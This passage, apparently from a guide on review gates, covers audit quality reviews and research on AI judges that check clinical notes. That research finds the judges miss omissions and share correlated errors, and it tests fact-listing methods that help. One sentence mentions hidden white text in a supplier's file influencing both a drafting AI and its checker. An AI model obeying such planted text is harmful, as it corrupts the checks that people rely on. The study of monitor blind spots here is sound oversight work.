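Audits have one more gate, the engagement quality review. Under the PCAOB's rules for audits of US public companies, a firm can't let the client use the audit report until a reviewer outside the audit team has approved its release. The reviewer is normally another partner, and generally can't have led the same audit in either of the two previous years. They examine the team's most significant judgments, discuss them with the partner in charge, and read the supporting documents. They must refuse approval if the team lacks the evidence for its opinion.

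A partner from outside the team took no part in its earlier decisions and has no working relationship with the client to protect. In the earlier example of a division valued with a low discount rate and a high growth rate, the team checked each rate separately. An outside partner might well ask why both choices favour the client.

The reviewing partner still depends on the evidence the team collected. If nobody on the team opened a contract, the file contains nothing about it to question. The rules require this review for every such audit, so the eight deficient KPMG audits that inspectors found in 2025 should each have passed one. These cases don't give a catch rate, because inspection reports don't count the problems these reviewers had fixed before the opinion went out.

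A company could copy the arrangement by having someone from another department approve the riskiest classifications. That person should open at least one document the first officer did not cite; otherwise they will miss whatever that officer left out.

### Asking an AI whether anything is missing

An AI checker can read the whole file for much less than a second officer costs, and it won't defer to a colleague's reputation unless someone tells it about the colleague. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But the check only had to spot commands shown on the screen, and the compliance officer's worst problem is a missing fact.

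Many doctors now use an AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges, which compare these notes with the transcript. The researchers started with notes that recorded every important fact on a checked list drawn from the transcript. They removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a statement in others. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a false statement and 112 complete notes.

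They tried eight designs for the judge, which differed in whether it checked accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Each judge assessed both a flawed note and the intact version. When the flaw was a false statement, the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the design and counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%.

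In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note and has no other version to compare it with. Among the designs with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two other designs flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves the judge nothing to look up, the same difficulty the compliance officer faces. Asking the judge eight times, rewording the instructions and using software to search for a better prompt all failed to produce a usable detector at these settings.

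### Listing the facts first

What helped was to turn one open question into many closed ones. The fullest version of the method has four steps:

1. An AI reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second pass removes facts that the transcript doesn't support and duplicates, and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter. About 38 remain.
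3. A judge takes each fact and decides whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all. It looks again at any fact it could not find.
4. The system flags the note if a fact graded as critical is absent.

If the transcript mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, for example, the judge has to look for it in the note. If the allergy is missing, the system reports "clindamycin allergy" and quotes the transcript, so the doctor knows what to check.

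The last step, the rule about critical facts, matters because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the share of facts a note covers. That share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a smaller test, a threshold on the average share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

The second successful method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, which tells the model to list the facts and then check the note for each one. The software search had already produced this prompt, but it worked poorly until the researchers gave the model enough room to reason.

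The last column of the table assumes that one note in ten has an omission.

| AI checker | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | Share of its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 12% |
| Four-step listing | 24.6% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Listing within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |

A doctor who followed up the first checker's flags would find an omission hardly more often than one who picked notes at random. The single prompt catches the most omissions and costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the four steps. But it returns only a score below ten, so the doctor still has to find out what is missing.

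Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score. This closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary judge and a method that returned a verdict on each fact, so the list alone did not account for the method's full advantage. The law students may likewise have benefited from separate questions about each requirement.

Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost always miss an omission when the note leaves a fact out of its proper place but includes it under another heading. The four-step method caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. The four-step method is also worse than an ordinary judge at ranking notes with false statements, so an organisation would need a separate check for those.

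On 261 notes from three commercial products, false alarms rose to 22% for the four steps and 44% for the single prompt, because real notes leave out far more than one fact. Some of these alarms may therefore have flagged real omissions that an earlier panel had not recorded. With a stricter threshold set using the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others. A company that buys such a checker should set the threshold using its own files.

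The size of the problem also depends on the model. When the researchers switched to a Gemini model, one ordinary design flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. That model also had to reason before answering, so the improvement may have come from the new model or from the reasoning. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the four-step method themselves, but they have released their test set, so others can check their results.

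### When the checker makes the drafter's mistake

An AI that lists facts from the recruitment file can help only if it recognises the important one. If it mistakes "match value" for a formatting detail, it will list "the tool standardises match values" and then confirm that the summary covers formatting. The drafting AI and the checking AI may have been trained on much the same text, and both read the same misleading sales brochure. Hidden white text in a supplier's file could also affect both.

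The evidence on shared mistakes mostly compares AI judges with each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked three leading models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

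For two judges with the same error rate m and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs (m = 8%) and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.64% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%. The second judge would then repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, even though it is right on 92% of all pairs. If an AI drafter and its checker were related in this way, a company that knew only the 92% figure would badly overestimate how many of the drafter's errors the checker catches.

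More judges help less than their number suggests. In a larger group of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two styles of prompt each, the average correlation was only 0.21. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

That gives about 3.5 for the ten judges and 1.4 for the three leading models. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain, not how often a majority will be right.

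Choosing a second model from a different developer may not prevent shared errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and among more accurate models. But the errors of the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as correlated across developers as within one. Pairing a leading model with a smaller one brought the correlation down to 0.07, but smaller models make many more errors. On one of the two sets of questions, the three leading models got 93% right by voting, against 92% for a mixed group of eleven. The mixed group did better on the other set.

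A second reviewer can make the same mistakes as the first even if it is a different kind of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training, both kinds of model reading the rules too literally, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers. If the raters' answers are wrong, two models counted as making the same mistake may both be right.

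Song's own experiment is closer to an approval gate, because it has a drafter and a checker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, in new sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. The gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from variety, because the combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one.

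The experiment also doesn't test the worst case, in which the checker misses an error because it shares the misunderstanding that caused the drafter to make it. The errors in the experiment were planted, so a checker that uses the same model as the drafter has no particular reason to overlook them. A company can test for shared blind spots by collecting wrong drafts that officers caught by reading the file and counting how many the checker would have passed.

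### Work for people

Someone has to decide which facts matter. In the study of clinical notes, two leading models that graded the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance. Another pair of models agreed much better when they followed written criteria. Even so, a physician on the research team who graded ten missing facts that the system had called critical agreed at first about only one. After looking at the context, the physician agreed about six and considered all ten clinically relevant. For the recruitment tool, a lawyer should write down in advance that any output that compares applicants is critical. An AI can then search every file for such outputs.

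People can also get evidence from outside the file. If the technical documentation doesn't explain the match value, an officer can call the engineer who built the system, while a second model can only guess. When two AIs agree on a doubtful point, that call may be the best use of a second reviewer's time.

Reviewers may need to keep drafting to stay good at catching errors. In *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality*, staff auditors who had first prepared basic audit work found more of the mechanical errors planted in workpapers than staff who had only reviewed. An officer who regularly classifies a few products without seeing an AI draft gets that practice, and the company can compare the officer's independent answers with the AI's.

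The time a second human reviewer takes to find each remaining error depends heavily on how much the two reviewers' misses overlap. At the rebuilt gate in the compliance example, seven wrong classifications still got through in the listed areas. A second officer would need 300 hours to repeat all 200 classifications at 90 minutes each. If that officer caught 80% of the seven, each error found would take about 54 hours. If the two officers tended to miss the same errors and the second caught only 30%, each would take about 143 hours.

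Suppose an AI checks the 200 classifications first and performs as well as the single prompt did on the constructed clinical notes. It would flag two or three of the seven errors and 12 of the 193 correct classifications. An officer could recheck those files in about 22 hours, or about 8 hours for each error found, provided the officer recognised the errors in the flagged files. At the 44% false-alarm rate from the real notes, the officer would have to reread 85 correct files, which would take 128 hours.

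If a wrong classification loses the company 1,000 hours, as assumed earlier, even the second officer with similar blind spots is worth adding. The AI check should still come first because it takes less time. The second officer should work without seeing its result, since an empty list of flags could reassure them just as the original draft can.
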